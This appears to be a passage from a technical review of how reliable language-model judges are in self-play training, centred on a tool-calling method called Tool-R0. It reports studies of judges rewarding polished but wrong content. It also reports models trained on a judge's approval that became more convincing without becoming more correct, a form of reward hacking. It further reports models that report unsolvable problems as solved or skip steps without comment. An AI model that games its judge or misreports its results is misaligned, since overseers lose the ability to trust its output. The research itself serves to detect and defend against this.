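| Qwen3-8B | 20.6% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

The second column is closer to the judge's situation and gives some reason for optimism about using a model to judge tasks. But even with the instruction, these models missed a quarter or more of the flaws, and all the models in the study had at least 8 billion parameters. The rates also exclude false alarms on sound problems, so they don't measure how well the models would filter tasks.

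The first column is closer to the Solver's situation when it attempts a task. Even if the Solver detects a flaw, reporting it brings no reward, because the accuracy reward depends on matching the gold call.

Models often answer a flawed problem even when they notice the flaw. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* that models could detect unreasonable problems but still made up solutions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between detecting a flaw and declining to answer, but did not close it.

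In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026), newer versions of models rejected more of the flawed problems than the versions they replaced. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on 19 of 24 pairs and worse on none. Eight replies from one of the older or smaller models noted a flaw, but five of them still gave numbers for a state that can't exist, such as the remaining strength of a structure loaded past collapse. The other three changed the problem to make it solvable.

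Outside mathematics, models also struggle to notice flaws without being asked to look for them. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 recent models noticed false premises in requests for recommendations only about 52% of the time.

One result seems to contradict all this. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gave models logic problems with facts missing and asked how many were missing, from zero to four. The models answered "zero" for only 0.6% of these problems. However, the question suggests that something may be missing, and a model that always answered "two" would do even better on this measure. The models also had trouble saying how many facts were missing and which ones they needed.

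*QuestBench* (2025) likewise found only a weak correlation between detecting that a problem is incomplete and identifying the missing fact. Larger models weren't always much better at detection, and on planning problems no model beat random guessing by more than 5%. A judge could therefore mark a task down as incomplete without having identified the missing fact.

### Tool requests with something left out

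Several studies test language models on incomplete tool requests. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) uses 599 requests made by removing details by hand from complete ones. For example, a question about the weather in Pittsburgh became "What is the weather?" Each request still points to one function but lacks a value that function needs.

Models sometimes handle requests with missing details well, but they can fail when a request needs a function they don't have. In one example from *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user says "fill up my car" and Qwen3-8B correctly asks how many litres. When the researchers removed the refuelling function and the user asked for fuel and then for the engine to be started, the model skipped the fuel without comment and started the engine.

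Models also invent information that a request leaves out. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company, and the untrained model picks Apple and adds it. If a Generator wrote this task with Apple in the gold call, Tool-R0's value check would apply a small penalty because the request never mentions Apple. Iskander and colleagues found that unspecific requests were more likely to have wrong values in their gold calls.

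So a program can catch many requests with a missing value, and a judge is needed more for requests with several reasonable readings. *AM-Bench* (2026) separates these conditions as "missing" and "ambiguous". The vague Lisbon request is ambiguous, so a judge's success on requests with a missing value, such as "What is the weather?", is weak evidence that it would catch the Lisbon request.

### Which criteria models score as people do

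Researchers who generate questions for reading tests and teaching have long rated them on several criteria. *QGEval* (2024) defines two that a self-play judge also has to assess: clarity, which means the question is unambiguous and not too general, and answer consistency, which means the supplied answer answers the question.

Published agreement figures are often weak evidence of how well a model judges individual questions. *Dr.Academy* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.947 between automatic and human scores, but the scores are for whole models. A judge could rank models correctly by the average quality of their questions while misjudging many individual questions, and training depends on the individual scores. *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a model to score fluency, relevance and answerability,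 and justifies this partly by citing a correlation of 0.7 from an earlier study. A single overall correlation can't show whether the judge is as good at scoring answerability as fluency.

Iskander and colleagues report results separately for each criterion. These are GPT-3.5's results on the 50 ToolBench tasks. "Caught" is the share of bad tasks that GPT-3.5 flagged, and "precision" is the share of flagged tasks that were bad.

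| Criterion | Direct verdict: caught / precision | Indirect method: caught / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 36% / 56% | 84% / 70% |
| Coherence between parts | 46% / 50% | 77% / 62% |
| Values in the call match the request | 71% / 69% | 92% / 63% |
| Functions can do what the user asks | 78% / 70% | – |
| Call covers the whole request | 60% / 64% | – |

When giving a direct verdict, the model did best when it could compare the request with something concrete, such as the list of functions or the values in the call, and worst on specificity, where it had to notice that something was absent. This fits a result from Liang and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o to repair questions already identified as flawed. It fixed 93% of those with unclear wording but only 49% of those with missing information. Repairing a question and judging it are different tasks, but both require the model to work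 out what is missing.

In the indirect method, the model judged coherence by checking whether each sentence followed naturally from the one before. To check values, it first copied them from the request and then compared them with the gold call. This second check would suit Tool-R0's example of a trip to Paris, because the judge would have to write down "first week of July" before comparing it with a flight on 1 June.

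## Whether judges reward fluent wording over substance

A judge may pass a vague task because the missing detail is hard to notice, or because the task is well written and the judge treats good writing as good content. The second possibility is worse for self-play, since a Generator can probably improve its wording much more easily than its tasks. Researchers distinguish the two by changing a text's wording while keeping its content, or by damaging the content while keeping the polish. The experiments below use answers, factual claims and research ideas rather than questions, and none trains a model on the judge's scores.

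### Polished text with weak content

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 15 versions of each. Some versions differ only in style, for example by being wordier, more confident or full of grand claims. Others change the substance by removing the support for the idea, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. Six judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. These are the results when the judges saw only the idea:

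| Judge | Change in score from style alone | Idea with more substance scores higher | Plain strong idea beats dressed-up weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.49 | 16% | 61% |
| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 0.48 | 45% | 72% |

The judges differ too much to support a general conclusion about language models. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, almost never scored the strong idea higher than the weak one. Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model with half as many parameters, nearly always scored the strong idea higher when the weak idea was worded more fluently.

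A tie counts as a failure in this experiment, so a low percentage can mean either that the judge preferred the weak idea or that it gave both ideas the same score. The difference matters for training because tied scores cancel within a group, so the outcome depends on the other rewards, while a preference for the weak idea pushes the Generator in the wrong direction. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review papers, scored 0% in both of the last two columns when it also received background literature from the idea's field. Style hardly affected its scores in that run, so it was probably giving almost every idea the same score. Llama-3.1-8B's 1% is more worrying because style affected its scores more than any other judge's, so it probably did prefer the weak ideas in polished wording.

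The extra hype doesn't seem to be why the judges accepted weak ideas. If it were, the last column should be lower than the middle one, but it is higher for four of the six judges and one point lower for the other two. The comparison isn't clean, because the middle column includes pairs in which a sound idea competes with an enriched version of itself, and those may be harder to tell apart. Still, many of these judges seem to have trouble recognising substance even without added persuasive language.

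Style alone also changed which ideas ranked highest. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30 differed from those in the ranking of the plain versions.

Some judges have even given high scores to responses with no content at all.

### Formatting and length

Formatting is easier to test than rhetoric, because headings and bullet points can change while every fact stays the same. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared answers in plain prose with the same answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. The style bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. A judge that chose Markdown in 88% of pairs and prose in 12% would score 0.76. In a second set of pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long.

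| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Most of the preference for Markdown among four of the five judges looks like bias, though some preference would be reasonable if Markdown is easier to read. On 30 of the pairs, these four judges chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o, the oldest commercial model in the group, was close to the human rate at 53%.

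The preference for length is less uniform. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one in at least 88% of cases, so the two that don't reward padding still penalize missing content. This is only weak evidence that judges may also penalize vague tasks, because a cut-off answer has an obvious gap, while a vague task such as "anything I should know?" is a complete sentence.

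These effect sizes depend on the test material. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures style bias by putting a single bullet point before a factual answer, and warns that the result depends on the answer's length.

Older work on judges paid more attention to position bias, the tendency to choose whichever answer comes first or second. This bias has largely disappeared in the five models Soumik tested, none of which scored above 0.04 for it. The next study found that it persists in very small models, including new ones.

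### Whether one criterion affects another

A halo effect occurs when a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. For example, a judge might give a task a high coherence score because its wording is fluent.

Ji and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because their judges scored five criteria separately. Style-only changes moved the clarity score by 1.185 points on average and the feasibility score by 0.702. The average over all five criteria was 0.566, so if that is a simple mean, the other three moved by about 0.31 on average. A change in clarity is reasonable because clarity depends partly on style, but feasibility shouldn't change, since rewriting a proposal more confidently doesn't make it easier to carry out.

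However, the measure can't show whether better style raised the feasibility score. The published formula starts from the plain version of an idea and compares what a style does to its score with what a simple paraphrase does:

|(style − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)| = |style − paraphrase|

The plain score cancels out, and the absolute value removes the direction of the change. A style that always lowered feasibility scores would therefore produce the same number as one that always raised them, and so would a judge whose scores varied at random. Annotators found that about 93% of a sample of the rewrites kept the original substance and about 90% kept the same quality, so a small part of the change may reflect real differences in the text.

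In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give indirect evidence from a much larger experiment. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, choose the better response in each pair. In separate calls, each judge compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as specificity and fluency, once with the responses in each order. A comparison counts only if the judge gave the same verdict both times.

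Two judges often agree about an attribute even when they disagree about which response is better. But this depends on the attribute. The table shows how often pairs of judges agreed:

| Attribute | When they chose the same winner | When they chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| Coherence | 90.9% | 78.0% |
| Fluency | 85.6% | 71.3% |
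| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Judgements of correctness vary with which response the judge prefers, as do judgements of coherence and fluency to a lesser extent, while judgements of verbosity and specificity hardly vary. This is consistent with a halo effect, in which a judge would tend to find a response more correct and coherent because it prefers that response. The influence could also run the other way, since correctness is a good reason to prefer a response. The attribute questions were asked in separate calls, so a judge can't simply have been staying consistent with a verdict it had just written.

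Tool-R0's judge gives a single score for both the clarity of the request and its match with the gold call, so a score of 4 doesn't show which one lowered the score.

The smallest judges had trouble judging attributes. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B chose the second response about 80% of the time, whichever response came second. They gave the same verdict in both orders for only 16.5% and 10.6% of comparisons, respectively, compared with at least 27% for every other judge. Tool-R0's judges are similar in size. They score one task at a time, so position bias can't affect them, but the result suggests that models of this size have difficulty assessing qualities such as specificity.

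### Vagueness and apparent detail

*JudgeProfile* also offers some evidence on whether vagueness helps a response. For each attribute, Cao and colleagues report an "accuracy", which is how often the response with more of that attribute is the one the dataset labels as better. The judge's own choice of winner doesn't affect this figure. The labels come from people, AI systems or benchmark answers. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the attribute doesn't help to predict the labelled winner.

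To study the judges' own choices, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each judge's preferred response from that judge's attribute comparisons. An attribute's weight shows how strongly it predicts the choice when the other attributes are taken into account, but not in which direction. The weights given below have an average of 1 across all 87 attributes.

| Attribute | Response with more of it has the winning label | Weight in judges' own choices |
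|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 78.8% | 3.94 |
| Fluency | 72.5% | 0.78 |
| Clarity | 70.6% | 1.56 |
| Depth | 64.7% | 0.27 |
| Specificity | 64.1% | 0.59 |
| Formatting | 61.2% | 0.41 |
| Verbosity | 58.7% | 0.80 |

The more specific response had the winning label almost two thirds of the time, and the deeper response had it slightly more often than that. This is evidence against any simple claim that vague text does well. In the judges' own choices, correctness had about five times the weight of fluency, so these judges don't simply choose whatever reads best.

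Fluency predicts the labels better than specificity does (72.5% against 64.1%), but this doesn't show that wording matters more. The two percentages come from different sets of pairs, because judges gave consistent verdicts on specificity in 64.6% of cases and on fluency in only 37.8%. Good responses also tend to be both correct and fluent, so fluency can predict the winner even if it didn't influence the choice. The low weight for specificity may also be misleading, because the list of 87 attributes includes detail level, depth, elaboration and informativeness, and the statistical model divides credit among attributes that often occur together.

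A judge can recognise that a response is more specific without preferring it. In one example, two responses gave advice about home workouts. All 19 judges in that comparison found the second more specific, but eight preferred the first, which the judges generally found more insightful. A judge could similarly notice that a request is vague and decide that this doesn't matter much. Tool-R0's rubric is meant to prevent that by assigning a 3 to vague questions with a matching call.

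How often the wordier response wins depends on who supplies the labels and how the dataset pairs its responses. It won 79% of the time in Nectar, which an AI system labeled, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a plausible but unmeasured risk that a judge will choose a long, vague guide to fixing a network fault over a short command that fixes it immediately.

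For generated tasks, apparent detail may be a bigger problem than obvious vagueness. "Specific" can mean that a text contains many details, or that it settles what the correct answer is. The two usually go together in an answer, but a question can be detailed without settling its correct answer. The Paris trip request in Tool-R0 gives two cities, a cabin class and the number of travelers, but leaves seven possible departure dates. Multi-Agent Evolve's judge gave a high score to a question about salt solutions that has exact quantities but no clear answer. A judge that rewards detail could mark down the vague Lisbon request and still approve both of these tasks.

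### Text from the judge's own model family

Researchers reported in 2024 that language models tend to prefer their own outputs to those of other models. If they also prefer their own generated tasks, Tool-R0 is an extreme case, because its judge and Generator start as the same model.

Soumik tested newer judges on 50 pairs in which one answer came from Gemini Pro and the other from Claude. The judges varied in which model they preferred and didn't consistently favor their own model family. Soumik also cites a 2026 finding that self-preference isn't strongly related to a judge's ability, so a more capable judge wouldn't necessarily be fairer.

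This experiment can't show whether self-preference remains after controlling for quality. It treats any preference as bias, which assumes that the Gemini and Claude answers are equally good. If Claude's answers were better, a Claude judge that correctly preferred them would look biased. A proper test needs an independent measure of each answer's quality, so that researchers can check whether a judge favors its own family among equally good answers. It should also include pairs in which the judge's own family gave the worse answer.

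Even if the judge prefers familiar wording, the preference might do little harm in Tool-R0. All four tasks in a group come from the same Generator, so an equal bonus would cancel out. The preference matters only if some tasks in the group get a larger bonus than others. For example, the judge might favor the request closest to what it would have written, which could reward bland, typical requests over unusual ones regardless of clarity.

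### What the judge can compare the text with

Good wording matters more when the judge sees only the answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that looked up the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The passages it found gave a price range per square foot, but the system wrongly answered that they didn't allow the cost to be determined. The answer was vague but sounded careful, and a judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed the error and quoted the range.

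Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested this on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using the most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, did not make up for the missing document.

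Hiding the source can make a judge too harsh as well as too lenient. On summaries of news articles, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones. The prompt listed kinds of errors to look for, and the software kept any error reported in any of three runs, so this setup encouraged flagging more than Tool-R0's does.

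The material given to a judge has to suit the task. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the article together with a correct summary written by a person, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. Many different summaries of an article can be good, and the judge seems to have objected to sentences that the supplied summary left out. A reference did help on questions with only one correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither source nor reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. Part of that advantage is trivial, because a correct answer often repeats the reference word for word.

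A judge can also compare an answer with its own guess. In another test, the judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it saw the question too. The wording of the two prompts also differed, but Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to expect a certain answer and reject those that didn't match. In Tool-R0, the same tendency would more likely make the judge approve tasks it should reject. If both models tend to read "anything I should know?" as a question about the weather, the forecast call will match what the judge expects, and the request will seem clear.

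Tool-R0's judge receives enough information to detect that the month is July in the request but June in the call, and that three functions on the menu fit the vague Lisbon request. It can't check what the user wanted, because there is no user. The gold call is the closest thing to a statement of the user's intention, and it may make the request look less vague by suggesting which reading to choose.

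Kumar and colleagues say they recorded their predictions in a private repository before running the experiments, though outsiders can't yet verify this. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set, and most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. The benefit of showing the judge the source is much better supported than the theory. On the labelled claims, this benefit appeared in all 11 parts of the dataset.

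### Agreement with people, stronger judges and rubrics

Despite these biases, judges often agree with people reasonably well. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Where the studies checked a judge against experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, although it varied a lot from task to task. This is good evidence that judges respond to more than style, but it doesn't rule out a style bias, because a judge can agree with experts on most cases while getting the well-written bad ones wrong.

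Larger judges tend to do better, up to a point. In *JudgeProfile*, the share of reference labels that a judge matched rose from 47.9% for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 59.3% for the 2-billion-parameter version, 63.8% at 4 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion. The 397-billion-parameter version reached only 69.1%, and the best judge, Kimi K3, reached 72.7%. The labels partly reflect taste, so 100% isn't realistic. About half of the rise between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters comes by 2 billion, which is within Tool-R0's range of sizes. The other half comes above that, so a moderately larger judge could still help.

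Better instructions also help. Soumik combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. On 400 pairs, agreement with human preferences rose by 7.5 points to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 11.5 points to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. The smaller gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could be chance. A judge that scores single tasks can use the rubric and the reasoning, but not the order swap. Reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points. But in the earlier result from Wang and colleagues, reasoning often made averaged scores less accurate, so it might help or hurt Tool-R0's judge.

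A rubric lists the criteria but leaves the judge to weigh them. Cao and colleagues wrote rubrics with the six attributes that best predicted each dataset's labels, and agreement with the labels rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points for four judges. When they instead asked about each attribute separately and used labelled examples to learn how to combine the answers, agreement rose by 2.5 to 4.8 points, beating the rubric for three of the four judges. Tool-R0 could use a similar method, with one question about whether the request is clear and another about whether the call fits it. A developer would need some labelled tasks to set the weights, though not many. In a related test with all 87 attributes, 256 labelled pairs from each dataset were enough to gain 1.7 to 4.1 points.

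Concrete instructions seem to work better than a general warning about style. Ji and colleagues asked judges to consider how style might influence them before scoring. Without background literature, the rate at which judges preferred the plainly worded strong idea rose from 63% to 85% for Qwen3.5-27B, but fell from 75% to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 94% to 83% for Qwen3.5-4B. A small model trained to identify the style and write instructions on what to ignore worked much better. Averaged over the four general-purpose judges and three settings, it raised the preference for the plainly worded strong idea from 55% to 90%. The change in score from style alone fell only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50, so the judges improved mainly by recognising substance.

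Kumar and colleagues found that listing the requirements an answer had to meet greatly reduced false complaints. Having the judge cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint also reduced them, from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer. A similar instruction for Tool-R0 would require the judge to quote the words in the request that support each value in the gold call. The judge would then be very likely to notice that the flight in the gold call is on 1 June while the request is for July.

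### From answers to questions

The biases could well carry over to generated tasks, since the same models judge both. The research ideas used by Ji and colleagues are probably the closest comparison, because they, like generated tasks, come without a correct answer to check against.

But these effects may be smaller in Tool-R0. A one-sentence request has no room for headings or a grand narrative, and Tool-R0 puts every task in the same format. The four tasks in a group also share a Generator and a specification, so they will often be similar in style. Both Soumik and Cao et al. had their judges compare two responses side by side, where even a slight preference can decide the winner. Tool-R0's judge scores one task at a time on a five-point scale, so a slight preference may not raise a 3 to a 4.

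Vagueness is also a different fault in a question than in an answer. A judge can notice that an answer is vague by comparing it with the question and seeing that requested information is missing. A vague question is often understandable, and the problem appears only when someone tries to decide on a single correct answer.

A direct test would vary wording and specificity independently. For the Lisbon request, the four versions might be:

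| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | "Could you tell me whether it will rain in Lisbon on 12 May?" | "I'm visiting Lisbon on 12 May and would love to know what to expect!" |
| Clumsy | "lisbon 12 may rain??" | "lisbon 12 may, what" |

All four requests would have the same menu and gold call. A judge that rewards substance should score both specific requests above both vague ones. Suppose the judge instead gave the polished vague request a 4 and the clumsy specific one a 3, and the Solver matched the gold call on half of its attempts at the vague request and all of its attempts at the specific one. Tool-R0's formula would make the judge's mistake much worse, giving the vague request a curriculum reward of 1.75 and the specific one 0.614, a reward nearly three times as large for the vague request.

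## What happens when a model is trained against its own judgement

If a judge mistakenly gives a 4 to a polished but vague request, training leads the Generator to write more requests like it, and the judge repeats the mistake on each one. An error rate measured on a fixed set of tasks therefore applies only before training begins, and can be much too low once the Generator has adapted to the judge.

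An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong answers, of which 90 are clumsy and 10 look right. The judge accepts 5% of the clumsy ones and all of the others, so its false-positive rate is 14.5%. The model is then trained to imitate only the wrong answers that the judge accepted, about 69% of which look right (10 out of 14.5). If the model's next wrong answers have the same proportions, the judge will accept about 71% of them, even though it is as strict as before with each kind of answer.

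### Self-play on school mathematics

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model on pairs of responses, making accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Each run had two rounds. Zhou then checked the model's final answers to 1,319 other questions against the known solutions, which neither the judge nor the training had used.

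| Average of three runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The model became no better at maths, but its judge accepted far more of its answers. To rule out a more lenient judge as the cause, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, that model's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy apart from the faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average, so extra length doesn't explain the rise.

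A control run also used DPO but rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy stayed almost the same, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. This is good evidence that the problem came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from DPO.

### Why a panel of judges didn't help

An obvious defence is to ask other models. Zhou had several judge the same answers, with these results from the run in which the effect was smallest:

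| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. In the run above, it was hardly stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on only 47% of the wrong answers.

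Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and two judges each accept 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge accepts 50% overall, so if their decisions were independent, both would accept 25% of the wrong answers. Instead, both accept 41%, because they tend to accept the same ones. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, both accept 81%. More generally, if each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises with a shared quality such as plausibility, the share that all of them accept is at least the product of their individual acceptance rates.

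Training the model to satisfy the whole panel raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, from 56% to 85%. Shen and colleagues let only 6% of flawed maths questions through by requiring five models to agree, but nobody had trained a model to write questions that those five would accept.

### How large the gap can get

Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

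```
pass rate = a(1 - m) + (1 - a)f
gap       = pass rate - a = (1 - a)f - am
```

The gap is largest, at 1 − *a*, when the judge accepts every wrong answer (*f* = 1) and rejects no correct ones (*m* = 0).

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it mostly follows from the fact that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. An experiment could break it only if accuracy fell during training, because Zhou uses the accuracy from before training for *a*. How close the measured gap comes to the bound is more informative:

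| Setting | Accuracy before | Largest possible gap | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, little reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, little reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The dramatic results in the first two rows come from models that Zhou had deliberately weakened. Zhou switched off their reasoning mode and made them reply in a short fixed format, which produced plenty of wrong answers to study. With full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were far fewer wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

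The effect also varied between models. It was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, whose judge was much stricter from the start and accepted only 13% of the wrong answers. With Gemma-3-12B, it appeared in three of five runs, in which the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy barely changed. All five runs used the same settings, so whether the effect appeared seems to have been partly a matter of chance.

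### Answering before judging

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the proposed answer if unsure, left its false-positive rate at 71.9%. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, and accepted the proposed answer only if the two matched. This method, called commit-first judging, cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the proposed answer the whole time. The sample had only 128 questions, so 1.2% means accepting about one wrong answer. Hiding the proposed answer gave similar rates on the full test set, 1.2% before training and 1.0% after.

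There is a simple reason why this works. A judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

Qwen3-4B was right 93% of the time when it solved the problems without seeing the proposed answers, which puts the limit at about 7%. The judge told to solve the problem first was far above this limit, so the proposed answer must have influenced it.

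Zhou also used the version with the hidden answer as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the change prevented reward hacking but did not make the model better at maths.

Some of the improvement may come from letting the model reason at greater length. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), while the model that solved the problems itself could write 2,048 with its reasoning mode on. Zhou attributes the improvement to the commitment, but a judge that can't write out its working would probably do badly with or without that commitment.

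Committing first also requires a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge picked the ones it liked, and hidden tests showed whether they worked. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, choosing among 16 programs instead of taking just one raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests only went from 27% to 29%. Committing first changed the gap as follows:

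| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

The smaller judge got worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. Tool-R0's main model is about the same size, but commit-first judging might still help there because choosing a tool call is usually much easier than writing a program.

### Committing to a tool call

In Tool-R0, the judge receives the gold call along with the request it scores, as Zhou's judge received the proposed answer. A similar remedy would be to have the Solver write its own call from the request and the menu before it receives the gold one.

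Tool-R0 already does nearly this. In the eight attempts that Acikgoz and colleagues use to estimate difficulty, the Solver sees only the request and the menu. A commit-first judge that approved a task whenever its own call matched would approve it with probability *p*, the Solver's success rate, which the difficulty reward already uses. Suppose *p* replaced the coherence reward:

| Lisbon request | Difficulty reward | *p* | Sum |
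|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, always solved | 0.114 | 1 | 1.114 |
| Vague, half solved | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Tool-R0's formula gives the same totals when the judge scores the clear request 5 and the vague one 3, so the vague request still gets the higher total. The change would help more with the trip to Paris. An ordinary judge might overlook the wrong month and give that task a 4, worth 0.75, but *p* would almost certainly be zero.

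As with Tool-R0's later filters, agreement may only reflect a habit the two models share. It also doesn't show that the request is natural. "Call get_forecast for Lisbon on 12 May" would produce perfect agreement, but hardly any real user would write it.

The second bound depends on the Solver's accuracy on tasks whose gold call is wrong, so it matters that the Solver and Generator start as the same model. If they share weaknesses, the Solver is most likely to be wrong on those same tasks. Tool-R0's 1.5-billion-parameter Solver averaged about 25% on the benchmarks before training and 48% afterwards. If it were equally accurate on tasks with wrong gold calls, the bound would allow false-positive rates of up to 75% and 52%. The real rates should be lower, since two wrong calls often differ, but that is a weak guarantee. Zhou had a Qwen model solve the problems in his Gemma runs, and using a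 different model to check the gold calls would make sense in Tool-R0 too.

The Solver's eight calls could provide more information than *p*. On the vague Lisbon request they might be spread over three functions, while on a clear but difficult request they would more often use the right function with different arguments. The software already has the calls, so it would need almost no extra computation to penalise tasks whose calls are spread over several functions. This is untested, and it would also penalise clear requests with a confusing menu.

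Zhou's first bound also applies to tasks, with the share of sound tasks in place of accuracy. The judge can overstate that share by at most 10 points if 90% of the Generator's tasks are sound, but by up to 70 points if 30% are. A small Generator early in training therefore has the most room to exploit its judge.

### Keeping bad tasks out of training

A developer can also stop bad tasks from reaching the training data, whatever reward they earn. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) calls such a filter a gate and compares its effect with that of the rewards. The Generator wrote short Python programs, and the Solver had to predict what each would print. The gate ran every program twice and admitted it only if it worked and printed the same thing both times.

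One version of the Solver earned rewards for correct predictions, and another for agreeing with its own other attempts. The Generator's reward rose with the Solver's failure rate, measured against either the true output or the output the Generator had claimed. The starting accuracy was about 0.14.

| Solver's reward | Generator's reward uses | Accuracy with gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
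| Correct answers | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Correct answers | Claimed output | – | 0.006 |
| Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.007 |

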